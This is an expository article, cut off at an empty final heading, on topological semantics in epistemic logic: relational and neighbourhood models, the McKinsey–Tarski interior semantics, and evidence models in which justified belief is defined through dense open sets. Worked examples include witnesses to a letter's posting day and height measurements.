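# Topological semantics for knowledge, belief and evidence

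## Possible-worlds models, topological spaces and the interior operator

Topological semantics models what people know and believe in terms of the evidence they have. It belongs to epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, and uses topology, the abstract study of nearness. The models consist of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. A piece of evidence is the set of worlds where it is true. Together, the pieces of evidence generate a topology, which is used to define belief and knowledge. Baltag, Bezhanishvili and colleagues set out the approach in detail in *Justified Belief, Knowledge, and the Topology of Evidence*, starting from evidence models that Johan van Benthem and Eric Pacuit had proposed in 2011.

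The approach draws on two older lines of work: the possible-worlds treatment of knowledge, which goes back to the 1960s, and a topological reading of modal logic from the 1930s and 1940s. (Modal logic is the logic of operators such as "necessarily" or "the agent knows that".)

### Knowledge as truth at all accessible worlds

In a possible-worlds model, a proposition is the set of worlds at which it is true. "P and Q" is the intersection P ∩ Q, "not P" is the set of worlds not in P, and P entails Q when every world in P is also in Q, written P ⊆ Q.

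Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) pioneered the use of possible-worlds models in epistemic logic. At any given world, the agent can rule out some worlds but not others. A relational model, or Kripke model, has a set X of worlds, a valuation that fixes where each atomic sentence is true, and an accessibility relation. R(x) is the set of worlds accessible from x, which are those the agent cannot rule out when x is the actual world. The agent knows P at x, written KP, exactly when P is true at every world in R(x).

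Suppose a traveller is waiting for a train, and there are three possible worlds, in which the train is on time (o), late (l) or cancelled (c). A reliable departure board shows "running" at o and l, and "cancelled" at c. The worlds the traveller considers possible are therefore R(o) = R(l) = {o, l} and R(c) = {c}. At o, the traveller knows that the train will come, since this is true at both o and l. They do not know that it is on time, since it is late at l. They also know that they do not know this, because they do not know it at either world they consider possible.

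If the board is faulty and still shows "running" when the train is cancelled, the traveller at c will wrongly believe that a train is coming. An accessibility relation for belief represents this by giving all three worlds the same accessible set, {o, l}. World c is then not accessible from itself, which is how relational models allow false belief.

If a board that is showing the truth can give knowledge, then at o the traveller knows that a train is coming. At c they do not know this, because no train is coming, but everything looks to them just as it does at o. So for knowledge, R(o) = R(l) = {o, l} as before, while R(c) = {o, l, c}. At c the traveller therefore does not know that they do not know that a train is coming.

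As the example suggests, the general laws of knowledge and belief depend on the shape of the accessibility relation. Bjorndahl and Özgün (2016), in *Logic and Topology for Knowledge, Knowability, and Belief*, define the standard systems from the six axioms in the following table. The box □ stands for whichever operator is at issue, K for knowledge or B for belief. (Axiom K and the operator K share a letter for historical reasons only.)

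| Axiom | Formula | In words, for knowledge or belief | Condition on accessibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q) | An agent who knows P, and knows that P implies Q, knows Q | None |
| T | □P → P | What the agent knows is true | Every world has access to itself |
| D | □P → ¬□¬P | The agent does not believe both P and not-P | Every world has access to some world |
| 4 | □P → □□P | An agent who knows P knows that they know it | Whatever is accessible in two steps is accessible in one |
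| 5 | ¬□P → □¬□P | An agent who does not know P knows that they do not | Worlds accessible from the same world have access to each other |
| .2 | ¬□¬□P → □¬□¬P | An agent who cannot exclude that they know P knows that they do not know not-P | Worlds accessible from the same world have access to some common world |

Axiom .2, the least familiar, means that if what an agent knows is compatible with their knowing P, it is not also compatible with their knowing not-P.

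Each of the four systems used below also has the necessitation rule, by which □P is a theorem whenever P is. S4 consists of K, T and 4. Adding .2 to S4 gives S4.2, and adding 5 to S4 gives S5, which is stronger than S4.2. KD45, the usual logic of belief, has K, D, 4 and 5, with the consistency axiom D in place of the truth axiom T. Each system proves exactly the formulas that hold in every relational model whose accessibility relation meets the conditions matching its axioms. The reliable board gives an S5 model. The faulty board satisfies S4.2 but violates 5 at c when read for knowledge, and gives a KD45 model when read for belief.

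Scholars have long disagreed about which of these is the right logic of knowledge. Computer scientists often use S5, but many philosophers reject it because of cases like the faulty board, where someone who is mistaken cannot notice that they lack knowledge. Hintikka defended S4, and Wolfgang Lenzen and Robert Stalnaker defended S4.2.

### What an accessibility relation leaves out

The usual explanation of accessibility already involves evidence. Bjorndahl and Özgün describe the worlds accessible from w as those compatible with the agent's evidence at w. In their example, a person measures their height as 5 feet 10 inches, give or take an inch. This person knows that they are less than 6 feet tall because the measurement rules out every world in which they are 6 feet or taller.

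But the model records only the worlds that the measurement didn't rule out, not the measurement itself. Suppose two travellers both consider exactly o and l possible, one because of the board and the other because a friend telephoned from the train. Their relational models are the same, although they have different grounds for their beliefs and different news may undermine them. Baltag and colleagues' main criticism of the relational approach is that it has no way to represent the evidence behind knowledge or justified belief.

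The gap is clearer when evidence conflicts. Suppose the board shows "running" while a loudspeaker announces that the train is cancelled. No world is compatible with both. If accessible worlds had to fit all the evidence, there would be none, and the traveller would believe every proposition, since a claim about all members of an empty set is trivially true. Axiom D rules this out by requiring at least one accessible world, but it does not specify which. The modeller has to choose, and the model does not record the reason.

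Neighbourhood models, which Richard Montague and Dana Scott proposed in the 1960s, can keep the sources separate. Such a model assigns each world x a family N(x) of sets of worlds instead of a single set R(x). In *Modal Logics of Space*, van Benthem and Bezhanishvili take □P to hold at x when at least one set in N(x) is a subset of P. (In a stricter version, P itself must be a member of N(x).) A relational model is the special case in which N(x) has R(x) as its only member.

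With several sets in the family, □ no longer obeys all the familiar laws, because □P and □Q can both be true while □(P ∧ Q) is false. Suppose the board supplies the set {o, l}, "the train is running", and a porter's remark that the train is not on time supplies {l, c}. At every world x, the family N(x) consists of these two sets. Then □ holds of both propositions but not of their conjunction, "the train is running late", because the conjunction is {l} and neither set is contained in {l}. □ is still monotonic, meaning that if □P holds and P entails Q, then □Q holds too.

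This can be an advantage when modelling evidence. N(x) can contain both the board and the loudspeaker, one supporting "running" and the other "cancelled", without contradiction, because nothing requires the two to be combined. It is also a weakness, because a sensible traveller who hears the porter and reads the board will combine the two and conclude that the train is late. Modelling this inference requires a rule for combining evidence, and topology has one built in.

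### Topological spaces, with a height to measure

In the earlier example of a person measuring their height, the worlds are all the heights the person might have, in inches, so X is the set of positive real numbers. The simplest tests compare the person with a mark on the wall. One kind establishes "taller than a", which is the interval (a, ∞), and another establishes "shorter than b", which is the interval (0, b). Round brackets exclude the endpoint and square brackets include it. A person who is taller than 69 and shorter than 71 has a height in (69, 71), which is the reading "70, give or take an inch" without the endpoints.

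A *topology* on X is a family of subsets of X that contains the empty set, X itself, the intersection of any finite number of its members, and the union of any number of its members, finite or infinite. Its members are the *open* sets. Instead of listing them all, one usually starts with a family of subsets of X, called a *subbasis*. The finite intersections of subbasis sets form a *basis*, and the unions of basis sets are the open sets. The result is the smallest topology in which every subbasis set is open.

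In the example, the wall marks are the subbasis. Intersecting finitely many of them gives the bounded intervals (a, b), which form a basis together with the marks. The open sets are all unions of sets in this basis, such as "between 60 and 61, or between 70 and 71".

Measurement illustrates why a topology requires only finite intersections of open sets to be open. Consider the readings (69, 71), (69.5, 70.5), (69.75, 70.25) and so on, each twice as precise as the one before. The intersection of any finite number of them is an open interval. The intersection of all of them is {70}, which is not open because no open interval fits inside it. This corresponds to the fact that no finite series of measurements establishes that someone is exactly 70 inches tall.

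A set is *closed* if its complement is open. "At least 72 inches" is closed because its complement, "shorter than 72 inches", is open. The half-open interval [69, 71) is neither open nor closed, while X and the empty set are always both.

The *interior* of a set P, written Int(P), is the largest open set inside P, which is the union of all open sets inside P. The *closure*, Cl(P), is the smallest closed set that includes P. A world belongs to Int(P) if some open set containing it lies inside P, and to Cl(P) if every open set containing it overlaps P. For example, the interior of [69, 71] is (69, 71), and the closure of (69, 71) is [69, 71]. The two operators are dual, meaning that the closure of P is the complement of the interior of not-P.

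The last two definitions concern the size of a set. A set is *dense* if it meets every non-empty open set, or equivalently if its closure is the whole of X. "Not exactly 70 inches" is both open and dense, since it leaves out only one world and no measurement can confine the person's height to that world. A set is *nowhere dense* if its closure has an empty interior. The single height 70 is nowhere dense, and so is the set of heights that come to a whole number of inches. The definition mentions the closure because a set can have an empty interior and still be dense. For example, the set of heights that are a rational number of inches has an empty interior, since every interval also contains irrational numbers, but its closure is all of X. Baltag and colleagues base their account of belief on these two notions and treat nowhere dense sets as exceptions small enough to disregard.

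### The interior semantics

In 1944 J. C. C. McKinsey and Alfred Tarski published a study of modal logic that interprets the operator □ as the interior operator of a topological space. Tarski had begun working on this interpretation in 1938, well before relational models existed. In present-day terms, □P is true at a world x when some open set U contains x and lies inside P. The set of worlds at which □P is true is therefore Int(P). The dual operator ◇, short for ¬□¬, corresponds to closure.

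Let P be "shorter than 72 inches". Then □P is true at the world 70, because the interval (69, 71) contains 70 and lies inside P. It is also true at 71.9, but this requires a finer measurement, such as (71.85, 71.95). Now let Q be "at most 72 inches". Q is true at the world 72, but □Q is false there, because every open interval around 72 includes some greater heights.

McKinsey and Tarski were doing pure mathematics. The epistemic reading came later, partly through computer science. In *Issues of logic, algebra and topology in ontology*, Vickers (2008) recalls that his 1989 textbook, building on ideas of Michael Smyth and Samson Abramsky, presented open sets as observable properties and the axioms of topology as a logic of observations. Unions correspond to "or" and finite intersections to "and". To observe that at least one of a set of properties holds, even an infinite set, one only has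 to observe one of them. To observe that all of them hold, one has to observe each of them, so the set must be finite. Vickers notes that even a two-part "and" assumes that the two observations do not interfere with each other and can be made in either order.

Negation has no such counterpart. Seeing a lion at the zoo settles that there is a lion, but seeing none does not settle that there are no lions, since they may be asleep out of sight or on the savannah. So the complement of an open set need not be open. According to *Modal Logics for Topological Spaces*, Smyth first noticed this asymmetry in semi-decidable properties, for which a program can answer "yes" when the property holds but may run forever when it does not.

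The philosopher Kevin Kelly developed these ideas in connection with learning theory. There, an open proposition is verifiable, meaning that if it is true, some observation shows that it is true. A closed proposition is refutable, meaning that if it is false, some observation shows that it is false. "Exactly 70 inches" is refutable but not verifiable, as precise quantitative hypotheses generally are.

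What □P means for the agent depends on whose observations the open sets represent. In the height example every interval is open, however short, so □P is true at 71.9999 even if nobody owns an instrument that precise. Bjorndahl and Özgün distinguish "evidence-in-hand" from evidence that is merely "out there", and they read □P as "P is knowable", meaning that the agent could come to know it. Baltag and colleagues instead generate the topology from the evidence the agent already has, so an open set represents something the agent can put together now. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but the choice of open sets differs.

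### Why the interior operator obeys S4

The interior operator of every topological space has four properties, named after Kazimierz Kuratowski. Each has a short proof and corresponds to a part of S4.

- Int(P) ⊆ P corresponds to axiom T. If some open set contains x and lies inside P, then x is in P. Evidence that is true, and that entails P, guarantees P.
- Int(P) ⊆ Int(Int(P)) corresponds to axiom 4. Let U be an open set that contains x and lies inside P. The same U serves as a witness for every other world in it, so □P is true throughout U, and hence □□P is true at x.
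- Int(P ∩ Q) = Int(P) ∩ Int(Q) corresponds to the law that □(P ∧ Q) is equivalent to □P ∧ □Q, which does the work of axiom K. If U supports P at x and V supports Q at x, then U ∩ V is open, contains x, and supports both.
- Int(X) = X corresponds to necessitation. The whole space is open, so □ holds everywhere of whatever is true everywhere.

Neighbourhood models lacked the third property, so the board and the porter could each support a proposition without anything supporting the conjunction. In a topology, the intersection of their evidence, {l}, is itself an open set, so at l the traveller has combined evidence that the train is running late. This property covers only finite conjunctions. Van Benthem and Bezhanishvili point out that □ also distributes over infinite conjunctions in relational models, and they use shrinking intervals like those above to show that it does not in topological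 models. At the world 70, □ holds of each proposition in the series "within 1 inch of 70", "within half an inch", and so on, but not of their conjunction.

Conversely, any operator on sets that has the four properties is the interior operator of some topology. *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge* (2026) uses this fact to examine whether an operator defined from an agent's evidence comes from a topology. *Knowledge on a Budget* (2026) considers an operator that counts only the open sets within an agent's budget, and gives a three-world example in which every property fails except the one that matches T.

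McKinsey and Tarski proved that S4 is the logic of topological spaces, meaning that its theorems are exactly the formulas true at every point of every space under every valuation. The four properties ensure that every theorem is true in this sense. The converse, that S4 proves every such formula, now follows easily from the corresponding result for relational models, because every reflexive and transitive relational model can be rewritten as a topological one. They also proved the more surprising result that S4 is the logic of the real line alone, so any formula that S4 does not prove is false somewhere on the line under some valuation. The set of possible heights has the same topological structure as the real line, so the formulas valid in the example of the measured height are exactly those valid in all topological spaces.

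It follows that axiom 5 must fail somewhere on the line. Let P again be "shorter than 72 inches", and let the person be exactly 72 inches tall. P is false, so □P is false and ¬□P is true. But □¬□P is false, because every open interval around 72 contains heights slightly below 72, and □P is true at those heights. No measurement, however precise, can rule out that the person is slightly shorter than 72 inches, in which case a more precise measurement would verify P. In general, axiom 5 holds in a space only if every open set is also closed, that is, only if everything verifiable is also refutable.

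Axiom .2 also fails at 72, because every interval around 72 contains both worlds where P is verifiable and worlds where not-P is verifiable, which .2 rules out. So the logic of arbitrary spaces is only S4, and getting a stronger one requires restricting the class of spaces or changing the definition of knowledge.

### True evidence only

In one respect, the interior semantics gives a better account of knowledge than accessibility relations do. When □P is true, a definite open set makes it true, and one can ask which set it is. But whether □P is true at x depends only on the open sets that contain x, and so only on true evidence.

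Suppose that the person, who is in fact 70 inches tall, has used two tape measures. A sound one gives (69, 71), and one that has shrunk gives (73, 75). At the world 70, the interval (69, 71) makes □P true, where P is still "shorter than 72". The interval (73, 75) does not contain 70, so it has no effect on whether □P is true there. If □ means knowledge, the person knows that they are shorter than six feet, even though one of their two readings contradicts this and they cannot tell which tape to trust. If they were 74 inches tall and had the same two readings, they would know that they were not shorter than six feet. The difficulty, as Baltag, Bezhanishvili and Fernández González (2019) describe it in *Generic Models for Topological Evidence Logics*, is that the semantics equates knowing with having evidence.

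There is also no account of what this person believes. The operator □ cannot represent belief, because axiom T would make every belief true. If we dropped the requirement that the evidence be true and said that people believe whatever some piece of their evidence entails, the person with two tapes would believe both that they are shorter than 72 inches and that they are taller. The language is also too coarse in another respect. A world lies in the interior of P exactly when some basis set around it lies inside P, so □P does not distinguish a proposition that one direct observation supports from one that takes several observations to establish.

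Baltag and colleagues keep the interior operator but use it for the narrower notion of having true evidence for P. In their models, an agent's evidence may be false, and pieces of it may contradict each other. Belief and knowledge then depend on how the evidence for a proposition relates to the rest of the agent's evidence.

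## From pieces of evidence to justifications: the levels of coherence

In *Dynamic Logics of Evidence-Based Belief*, van Benthem and Pacuit (2011) introduced models in which evidence may be false and contradictory. A relational model loses the separate items of evidence, while they considered a list of every sentence the agent has received too detailed. They therefore recorded each item as a set of worlds and kept the sets separate. Baltag and colleagues later built a topology from these sets and used it to define a series of notions that require progressively more consistency in the agent's evidence.

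### Evidence models

An *evidence model* consists of a non-empty set X of possible worlds, a valuation, and a family of subsets of X, which are the agent's *pieces of evidence*. The family must exclude the empty set, so that no single piece is self-contradictory, and include X itself, which represents the agent's knowledge of the range of possibilities.

Nothing else restricts the family. A piece need not contain the actual world, so it may be false, and the agent need not know which pieces are true. Two pieces may have no world in common. The models contain no measure of how reliable each source is. As van Benthem and Pacuit put it, the sources may be unreliable and may contradict each other, but they are all the agent has for forming beliefs.

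As a running example, suppose someone posted a letter on day 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and an agent wants to know which. The agent hears from three witnesses. Ada says "day 1 or 2", Ben says "day 2 or 3", and Cleo says "day 3 or 4". The set of worlds is X = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, and the pieces of evidence are {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4} and X. Ada and Cleo cannot both be right. Day 5 remains possible because all three witnesses may be wrong.

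"Evidence" is broader here than in most epistemology, where it usually covers only what is true. Baltag and colleagues include testimony, observation and measurement, but also default assumptions, biases and a priori knowledge. Information counts as evidence if the agent starts out with it and it looks good enough to them.

Van Benthem and Pacuit do not require every superset of a piece of evidence to be a piece of evidence too. For example, Ada's statement entails that the letter did not go out on day 5, but {1, 2, 3, 4} need not be a piece of evidence. They regard closure under supersets as a property of the propositions that evidence supports, not of the evidence itself. The difference matters when an agent gives up evidence. Suppose one agent has only {1, 2} and X, while another has {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and X. At first their evidence supports exactly the same propositions. If both then discard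 every piece that entails "day 1 or 2", the second agent still has evidence for "day 1, 2 or 3", but the first does not.

In the most general evidence models, the agent may have different pieces of evidence at different worlds. Baltag and colleagues use only *uniform* models, in which the pieces are the same at every world, and so assume that agents are never wrong about what evidence they have or what it entails. Van Benthem and Pacuit also limited themselves to finite models. *Evidence and plausibility in neighborhood structures* (van Benthem, Fernández-Duque and Pacuit, 2013) removes this restriction and compares evidence models with Sergei Artemov's justification logic, which represents evidence in more detail. In justification logic, the formula t:P means that the agent believes P and that t is the justification for it. Here t is a symbolic term, and the logic has rules for operating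 on such terms. Evidence models have no such terms, so if two witnesses both say "day 1 or 2", the family of pieces contains the set {1, 2} only once.

### Bodies of evidence and combined evidence

To draw conclusions from several pieces of evidence, an agent has to combine them without contradiction. A *body of evidence* is a non-empty collection of pieces in which every finite subcollection is consistent, meaning that its pieces are all true at some world. In the letter example, a non-empty collection is a body of evidence if it does not contain both Ada's and Cleo's statements. A body *supports* P if P is true at every world where all its pieces are true. Ada's and Ben's statements together support "day 2", and Ben's and Cleo's support "day 3".

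The definition mentions finite parts because an infinite body of evidence may be inconsistent as a whole. Suppose an agent has infinitely many readings of someone's height: between 70 and 71 inches, between 70 and 70.5, between 70 and 70.25, and so on, with the endpoints excluded. Any finite number of these readings can be true together, but not all of them, since any height above 70 falls outside some of the intervals. The readings still count as a body of evidence because agents in these models combine only finitely many pieces at a time.

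*Combined evidence* is any non-empty intersection of finitely many pieces of evidence. The letter example has six such sets, namely the four pieces themselves and the intersections {2} and {3}. The intersection of Ada's and Cleo's statements is empty, so it does not count.

If two sets of combined evidence overlap, their intersection is again combined evidence. Since X is also combined evidence, these sets form a basis for a topology. This is the *evidential topology*, the smallest one in which every piece of evidence is open. A *topological evidence model*, or topo-e-model, is an evidence model together with its evidential topology. The topology adds no information of its own, because any family of sets generates exactly one. In the letter example, it has ten open sets:

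- the empty set and X
- {2} and {3}
- {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}
- {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3, 4} and {1, 2, 3, 4}

### Four ways of having evidence

The interior operator □ ignores false evidence and does not distinguish direct from combined evidence, so Baltag and colleagues also use three other operators. The last two columns of the table give the days on which each operator holds for two propositions about the letter.

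| Operator | True at world x when | P = "day 1 or 2" | P = "an even day" |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0P | Some piece of evidence entails P | All | None |
| EP | Some combined evidence entails P | All | All |
| □0P | Some piece of evidence that is true at x entails P | 1, 2 | None |
| □P | Some combined evidence that is true at x entails P | 1, 2 | 2 |

No single witness's statement entails "an even day", so E0 and □0 are false of it everywhere. But Ada's and Ben's statements together entail "day 2", so the agent always has combined evidence for "an even day". If the letter went out on day 2, this evidence is true. If it went out on day 4, "an even day" is still true but the agent's evidence for it is false, because Ada and Ben are both wrong.

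Of the four operators, only □ always holds of a conjunction when it holds of both conjuncts. E0 and E fail this test because Ada's and Cleo's statements make them hold of two propositions that contradict each other, and nothing is evidence for a contradiction. □0 fails because on day 2 the agent has a true piece of evidence for "day 1 or 2" and another for "day 2 or 3", but no single piece that entails "day 2". □ does hold of "day 2", because the agent can combine the two pieces into {2}.

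The truth values of E0P and EP do not vary from world to world, which is reasonable because they describe what evidence the agent has. Both operators can be recovered from □0 and □, since EP is true exactly when □P is true at some world, and likewise for E0P and □0P.

### Arguments

Different combinations of evidence may support the same conclusion. An *argument* for P is a union of one or more sets of combined evidence, each of which supports P. For example, Ben's and Cleo's statements each support "day 2, 3 or 4", so their union {2, 3, 4} is an argument for it. The sets that make up an argument may contradict each other. The union of {2}, which comes from Ada and Ben, and {3}, which comes from Ben and Cleo, is an argument for "day 2 or 3", although the letter went out on only one day.

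In topological terms, an argument for P is a non-empty open set included in P. The weakest argument for P is therefore Int(P), if it is not empty. An argument that is true at a world contains some combined evidence that is true there, so it cannot be true by luck while all the evidence in it is false.

However, having an argument for a proposition is not enough for belief, because an agent can have arguments for incompatible propositions. Here the agent has an argument for "day 2" and an argument for "day 3". Ada's statement is an argument for "day 1 or 2", while Cleo's is an argument against it.

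### Justifications

A *justification* for P is an argument for P that is consistent with all the agent's combined evidence, meaning an open set U ⊆ P that intersects every set of combined evidence. Since every non-empty open set includes some combined evidence, U also intersects every non-empty open set, so it is dense. A justification for P is therefore a dense open subset of P. Sedlár (2026), in *Non-classical Topological Evidence Logic*, calls this "coherent justification" and shows that it can also be expressed in intuitionistic and relevant logic.

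In the letter example, {2} and {3} are both combined evidence, so a dense set has to contain both 2 and 3. Containing both is also enough, because every non-empty open set contains 2 or 3. The five dense open sets are therefore {2, 3}, {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 3, 4} and X.

So Ada's statement, "day 1 or 2", is an argument but not a justification, because Ben's and Cleo's statements together support "day 3", which contradicts it. The agent has no justification for "day 1 or 2" at all, since no subset of {1, 2} contains 3. Ben's statement, "day 2 or 3", is a justification, so the agent also has a justification for everything it entails, such as that the letter did not go out on day 5. His statement qualifies only because it is compatible with everything the agent can put together from the other evidence. Ben is no more reliable than the others in this model.

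Consistency with each *piece* of evidence would not be enough to make an argument a justification. Suppose instead that Cleo had said "day 1 or 3". Ada's "day 1 or 2" would then be consistent with Cleo's statement and with Ben's "day 2 or 3". But Ben's and Cleo's statements together would support "day 3", which Ada's excludes. Each of the three statements would conflict with the other two combined in this way, so the strongest proposition the agent would have a justification for is "day 1, 2 or 3".

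### Levels of coherence

Each step of the construction has its own standard of consistency. In order of increasing demands, they are:

1. **A piece of evidence** is consistent by itself. Each witness describes something possible.
2. **A body of evidence** is consistent in all its finite parts. Ada's and Ben's statements form a body, but Ada's and Cleo's do not.
3. **A maximal body of evidence** is one to which the agent cannot add any further piece without losing this finite consistency. There are two in the letter example, which consist of X and Ben's statement together with either Ada's or Cleo's.
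4. **A justification** is consistent with all combined evidence, including the evidence that played no part in constructing it.

Van Benthem and colleagues call maximal bodies "scenarios". Every body of evidence is part of at least one scenario. In the infinite case, this follows from Zorn's lemma, a standard principle of set theory. A maximal body contains as much evidence as it can while staying consistent, but it can conflict with evidence outside it. In the letter example, one maximal body supports "day 2" and the other supports "day 3". An agent who chose one of them would have a consistent story but would ignore equally good evidence for a different one.

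A justification must be compatible with both stories, so {2, 3} is a justification and {2} is not. Van Benthem and Pacuit reached the same result in finite models by defining belief as what every maximal body supports. Infinite models are harder to handle. In the height example, all the readings can belong to one maximal body, and since no world satisfies all of them, this body supports every proposition, including contradictions.

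### Why justifications never conflict

Two arguments can contradict each other, but two justifications from the same evidence cannot. This follows from a short lemma: *if U is open and dense, and D is dense, then U ∩ D is dense.*

To prove this, take any non-empty open set V. We need to find a world that is in U, D and V. The set U ∩ V is non-empty because U is dense, and it is open because U and V are both open. Since D is dense, it has a world in common with U ∩ V, and that world is in all three sets.

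Suppose U is a justification for P and D is a justification for Q. Both sets are open and dense, so U ∩ D is open and dense too. Since it is included in P ∩ Q, it is a justification for "P and Q". It is also not empty, so P and Q are consistent with each other. In the letter example, the justifications {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4} intersect in {2, 3}, which is again a justification.

The same reasoning works for any finite number of justifications, but not for infinitely many. Suppose an agent has every open interval of heights as a piece of evidence. Then for each height r, the proposition "not exactly r inches" is open and dense, so the agent has a justification for it. But no height satisfies all of these propositions.

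The lemma requires at least one of the two sets to be open. With the same evidence about height, the sets for "a rational number of inches" and "an irrational number of inches" are both dense, so each proposition is consistent with all combined evidence, yet the sets have no member in common. The proof fails here because neither set is open, so the intersection of either one with an open set V need not be open.

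A justification must be open, so that it rests on evidence, and dense, so that no other evidence contradicts it. If consistency with the evidence were sufficient, an agent with these readings could justify two contradictory claims. The problem is even plainer for an agent who has no evidence about the letter except X. Every non-empty set of days is then dense, so "day 1" and "day 2" are each consistent with all the evidence, but the agent has no argument for either because the only non-empty open set is X.

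### Is this a coherence theory of justification?

Baltag and colleagues describe their view as "coherentist in spirit", but they also accept evidence that does not come from inference, such as perception. This places their view between two traditional theories of justification, foundationalism and coherentism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology*, foundationalists hold that chains of justification end in *basic beliefs*, whose justification does not come from other beliefs. Coherentists deny this and hold that a belief is justified only if it belongs to a coherent system of beliefs.

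Every argument consists of pieces of evidence, but these pieces are not the basic beliefs of standard foundationalism, because the agent may have no justification for them. On that view, a derived belief gets its justification from beliefs that are themselves justified. Suppose Ben had said nothing, so that the agent has only Ada's "day 1 or 2" and Cleo's "day 3 or 4". These contradict each other, so neither is a justification. Their union, {1, 2, 3, 4}, is open and dense, so the agent has a justification for "not day 5", although this conclusion rests on two statements that the agent is not justified in believing.

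The authors therefore have a good case against the label "foundationalist", at least in its traditional sense, but a weaker case for "coherentist". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* explains that coherence has traditionally meant mutual support or agreement, and not just the absence of conflict. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with three beliefs: that Joan is sitting, that 2 + 2 = 4, and that tomorrow is Wednesday. These beliefs are consistent but do not support each other. So a theory that only rules out incoherent beliefs is not yet a coherence theory.

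Density is an absence of conflict. If Ada is the only witness, her statement is a justification, even though only her word supports it. If ninety-nine other people agree with her, the model does not change, because {1, 2} was already a piece of evidence. If one person then says "day 3 or 4", the agent loses the justification for "day 1 or 2", however many people had agreed on it. For C. I. Lewis, by contrast, the agreement of independent witnesses was the central example of how coherence contributes to justification. He argued that even rather unreliable witnesses can make a story highly probable if they all tell it independently.

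Topological evidence models are closer to a moderate form of foundationalism, in which experience gives a belief some initial support that other evidence can defeat. In these models, a lone, uncontradicted witness provides such support. Baltag and colleagues would reply that a piece of evidence never justifies anything by itself, but only through its consistency with all the other evidence. But when there is no other evidence, this consistency is trivial, and the justification seems to come entirely from the witness's statement. The models still differ from moderate foundationalism in that they do not weigh evidence by its strength. A moderate foundationalist can say that a clear perception still justifies a belief despite a vague rumour to the contrary, whereas in these models the rumour is enough to prevent the perception from being a justification.

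The best precedent among coherentists is probably Keith Lehrer. *Justified Belief and the Topology of Evidence*, an earlier version of the account by Baltag, Bezhanishvili and colleagues, presents its definition as being in his spirit. Lehrer imagines a critic who raises objections to what a person accepts, and he counts the person as justified if they can meet them all. Similarly, a dense open set is an argument that survives every objection constructed from the agent's own evidence. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Lehrer's notion of coherence has little in common with mutual support, so "coherentist" is a fair description of the topological view in his sense of the word but misleading in the traditional sense.

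The view avoids some standard problems of coherentism, such as the isolation objection that a system of beliefs could be perfectly coherent without any contact with the world. In a topological evidence model, every justification contains evidence, which may come from perception. This gives the belief system input from outside but doesn't guarantee that the input is true, since all the evidence except X may be false.

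A conflict in one area should also not undermine beliefs about something unrelated. If justification required all of a person's beliefs to be consistent with each other, a contradiction in their views on set theory would leave them unjustified in believing that they are in pain. Density does not have this consequence. Suppose the agent in the letter example also has a report that it rained on Monday, and that rain is compatible with every possible day of posting. The report is then consistent with all combined evidence about the letter, so it is a justification even though Ada and Cleo contradict each other.

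A final objection is that many systems of belief may be equally coherent and yet incompatible. The two maximal bodies of evidence about the letter are a small example. The topological account answers this objection by accepting only arguments that are consistent with both bodies of evidence. The lemma guarantees that such arguments never conflict, but only within a single stock of evidence. An agent who has spoken only to Ada has a justification for "day 1 or 2", and an agent who has spoken only to Cleo has one for "day 3 or 4".

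## When a proposition counts as a justified belief

Baltag and colleagues define believing P as having a justification for P. Two justifications from the same evidence never conflict, so an agent can believe whatever they have a justification for without believing contradictory propositions. They arrived at this definition by repairing an earlier one by van Benthem and Pacuit, which uses maximal bodies of evidence and no topology. The two definitions agree when the agent has finitely many pieces of evidence but can differ when there are infinitely many.

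### What all maximal bodies support

On the *maximal-body definition* by van Benthem and Pacuit, the agent believes P if and only if every maximal body of evidence supports P.

In the letter example, one of the two maximal bodies of evidence supports every proposition true on day 2, and the other supports every proposition true on day 3. So the agent believes exactly the propositions that are true on both days. There are eight of them, because a proposition that includes days 2 and 3 may include or omit each of days 1, 4 and 5.

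The strongest of the eight is "day 2 or 3". Another is "day 2, 3 or 5", which follows from "day 2 or 3" even though no witness singled out day 5 and the proposition is not itself an open set.

### How consistent reports can lead to a contradiction

Suppose an agent is certain that a computer program will eventually stop, and wants to know at which step. The worlds are the possible stopping steps, the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. For every n, the agent has a report that the program does not stop before step n. This report is the set [n,∞) of all natural numbers from n upwards.

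Any finite number of these reports can be true together, since the one with the largest n entails the others. The whole family is therefore a body of evidence, and it is the only maximal one. But there is no largest number, so no world satisfies all the reports, and their intersection is empty. The empty set is a subset of every proposition, so the agent believes everything on the maximal-body definition, including contradictions.

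This cannot happen in finite models. To rule it out more generally, van Benthem and colleagues, who published the example, defined a model as *flat* if every piece of evidence contains a world that satisfies all the evidence in some maximal body. In a flat model, an agent who has a piece of evidence for P never believes not-P. Every finite model is flat. Some statements, such as "the agent believes a contradiction", are therefore true in certain infinite models but in no finite one, which means that the logic lacks the *finite model property*.

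Baltag and colleagues wanted a definition that works for all models. They regard inconsistent belief as "a bug, not a feature", and *Argument-based Belief in Topological Structures* (2017) describes infinite cases like this one as the main motivation for their change. They think the problem arises because the agent combines evidence finitely, checking only that finite collections are consistent, but then forms beliefs from the intersection of a body of evidence that may be infinite.

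Considering only the maximal *finite* bodies of evidence, which are always consistent, does not remove the mismatch. The program example has no maximal finite bodies, because the agent can extend any finite body with another report. Every proposition would then trivially satisfy a requirement on all maximal finite bodies, and the agent would again believe everything.

### Strong enough evidence

Baltag and colleagues solve this by looking for evidence strong enough to support P instead of the strongest evidence there is. On their *strengthening definition*, the agent believes P if and only if they can extend every finite body of evidence to a finite body that supports P.

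In the letter example, the agent can extend any finite body of evidence to one that supports "day 2 or 3". Adding Ben's statement narrows a body with Ada's down to day 2 and a body with Cleo's down to day 3. If the body includes neither, Ben's statement is enough by itself. But no extension of a body with Cleo's statement supports "day 1 or 2". The agent has the same eight beliefs as before.

In the program example, the agent believes that the program will run for at least a thousand steps, because they can add the report [1000,∞) to any finite body of evidence. More generally, they believe every proposition that is true of all but finitely many numbers. They do not believe a contradiction, because only a body with an empty intersection could support one, and no finite body has an empty intersection. The same reasoning applies to every model, so belief is always consistent, even when the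 evidence is contradictory.

### From strengthening to density

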